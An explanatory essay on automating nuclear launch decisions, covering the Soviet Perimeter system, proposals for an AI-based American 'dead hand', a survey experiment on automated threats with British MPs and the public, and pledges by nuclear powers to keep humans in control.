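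The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter. According to former officers, the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders, so it could serve its purpose without the Americans knowing about it. A leader who received an unclear warning of an American attack might feel pressure to launch before the missiles landed. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning turned out to be true. The secrecy still carried a risk, because an American planner could have wrongly believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

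David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system, without the officers, and rejected it. Such a system could have launched without an American attack. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis, it would have produced the light, radiation and shock that the system checked for, and it might also have cut off contact with the General Staff. If it had, every condition for launch would have been met. An officer in the bunker could have wondered why there had been only one explosion, much as Petrov wondered why there were only five missiles. Keeping the officer also weakened deterrence very little, because American leaders were unlikely to count on a Soviet officer showing mercy after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

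### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build a system of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the two have since repeated the proposal in a second article. Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time between a warning and an explosion. An attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order a reply, and an enemy who believed that might be tempted to try. The United States may therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", with the president choosing the responses in advance.

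The worry about time is reasonable, but more for leaders and their communications than for the weapons. American missile submarines at sea would survive the loss of Washington, so the United States doesn't have to reply within minutes, as long as somebody can still give a valid order. Governments have found less drastic ways to ensure that. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised others to launch in some circumstances. A British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only if the government has been destroyed. From 1968 the United States also had an automated network that, once a person had started it, could keep transmitting a launch order after the command centres were gone.

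False alarms are the more serious objection. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre add, in a War on the Rocks commentary, that Petrov also noticed that the early-warning radars had not picked up the missiles the satellites reported. Programmers could write both of his reasons into a machine, but only because they now know about 1983. The next false alarm may have a cause nobody has thought of. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In 2018 and 2019 faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

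An enemy, or a third country hoping to start a war between two others, could also break into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. Even researchers who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces mostly do not support using it for the launch decision. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who want to use it for early warning and for checking arms-control agreements, write that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making".

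Lowther and McGiffin could answer that a president with six minutes to decide isn't exercising much judgement either. That is true, and the sailor supervising the Phalanx has a similar problem. But the remedy is to give the president more time. A country with well-hidden submarines can do that, while one that doubts its ability to retaliate has a stronger motive to automate. The ChinaTalk podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* makes the same distinction, placing the United States in the first group and Russia in the second.

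### An experiment on members of parliament

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to guarantee retaliation. A state could also automate a threat in order to take something. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether that might work, using an imaginary crisis set in 2030. In it, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

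Respondents read one of two versions of the threat. In one, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times, first with 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and then with about 1,060 in February 2024. For the second run, they removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. In October 2024 they used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs), each of whom read both versions in random order.

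| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

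In the 2023 sample, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when he kept control. Under either threat, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft.

The results for MPs do not fit the theory that people back down because they find an automated threat more believable. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, but were still more likely to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Either is possible, but the effect may also be fragile. The nine-point difference represents only ten or eleven MPs, and the average shift was just 0.18 on a seven-point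 scale.

A further difficulty is that automation did not increase the perceived extra danger of crossing the line, which is what should make a government hold back. In the 2023 sample, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use by about 13 points if it did not. The MPs' answers show the same pattern. When the threat was automated, they put the risk at 39.1 per cent for crossing and 28.2 per cent for an accident, a gap of about 11 points. When Putin kept control, the figures were 38.5 and 26.3 per cent, a gap of about 12 points.

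Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could help the threatener, because the target may give in to escape the danger. That makes sense if giving in would lead Putin to switch the system off, but giving in would reduce the danger much less if the system stayed on while Russian troops held Estonia.

In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies also told respondents that the order was real and the machine was on, which is the hardest belief to create in practice. The experiment is therefore evidence of what an automated threat might do if believed, but little evidence of whether anyone would believe one. The record of nuclear threats made for gain is not encouraging. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

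### Backlash

A threat that succeeds may later harm the country that made it. Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to make the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these compared with the same threat under Putin's control. They think this may be because fear of Russia was already high, and support for disarmament already low, once any nuclear threat had been made.

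The earlier version of the study included a comparison that the published article leaves to its appendix. All respondents in the public samples first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that, both explicit threats increased fear of Russia and support for military spending, and reduced support for disarmament. They also worked better. In the 2023 sample, support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 per cent after the vague warning to 45 per cent after an explicit threat. Most of the backlash therefore seems to come from threatening nuclear war openly, and automation adds little to it. That is bad news for anyone hoping that public anger will discourage automation in particular. (The MPs were not asked these questions.)

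### The price of error

Suppose an automated threat makes a rival 20 percentage points more likely to give up something worth 10, and an accidental nuclear war would be a loss of 10,000. The threat then gains 2 on average, so it is worth making only if the chance of an accidental launch, over the whole time the system is switched on, is below 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 5,000. With the 9-point effect found among MPs, the limit would be about 1 in 11,000.

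No government could show that its system's risk of an accident was below 1 in 5,000 per crisis. By the usual statistical standard, that would take about 15,000 crises without an accident.

Even this calculation makes automation look better than it is, because it counts only accidents. Suppose the threat raises the rival's chance of yielding from 60 to 80 per cent. The rival still refuses one time in five, and if nobody can stop the machine, every refusal means war. The expected loss is 2,000, for a gain of 2. A threat that can't be stopped makes sense only if the rival is almost certain to yield, and nearly half of the British public sample in the experiment would not have yielded.

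A government that made this calculation would keep a hidden off switch and bluff. Its rival could make the same calculation and would suspect the switch existed. This is probably the best reason to doubt that automation solves the commitment problem when the prize is modest. The old doubt about whether a leader would carry out the threat becomes a doubt about whether the leader would have built the system without an override. Some leaders might, and a rival might not want to risk testing the threat.

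The case for automation is stronger for retaliation after a nuclear attack. By then the war that an automated system might have started is already happening, so the government has much less to lose by firing than it would in peacetime. An accident is still possible, but the government is protecting its own survival rather than part of someone else's territory. That may be why the one system known to have come close to a dead hand was built to respond to an attack.

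### Pledges to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to do any of this. France, Britain and the United States committed to human control in a joint paper in 2022. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* stresses that their statement was not a formal agreement. Donald Trump does not seem to have withdrawn from it since.

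In September 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, urged Trump to get a commitment from Xi on nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). They evidently did not think the Lima statement had settled the matter. Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, and met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

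Taken literally, the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI goes far beyond nuclear weapons and would cover a Phalanx in automatic mode. It could also require almost nothing, since switching on a Phalanx already involves a person. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

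The main exception is Russia, which had made no pledge of this kind as of January 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

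Formal arms control has fared worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless describes AI as one of the more promising subjects for cooperation. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but they have not formally committed to forgo them.

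The pledges also cover only the final decision to launch. A president who orders a launch because a computer has wrongly reported an attack has still kept the promise made in Lima. Nobody can check whether the promise is being kept, for the same reason that nobody can check an automated threat.

Even so, an unverifiable pledge to keep humans in control may be more useful against coercion than it looks. A state that wants to frighten a rival with an automated launch system has to announce it, and if the state has made the pledge, the announcement would publicly break it. Allies and neutral countries would not need inspectors to notice. The pledge offers no protection of this kind against a system like Perimeter, which its owners meant to keep secret.
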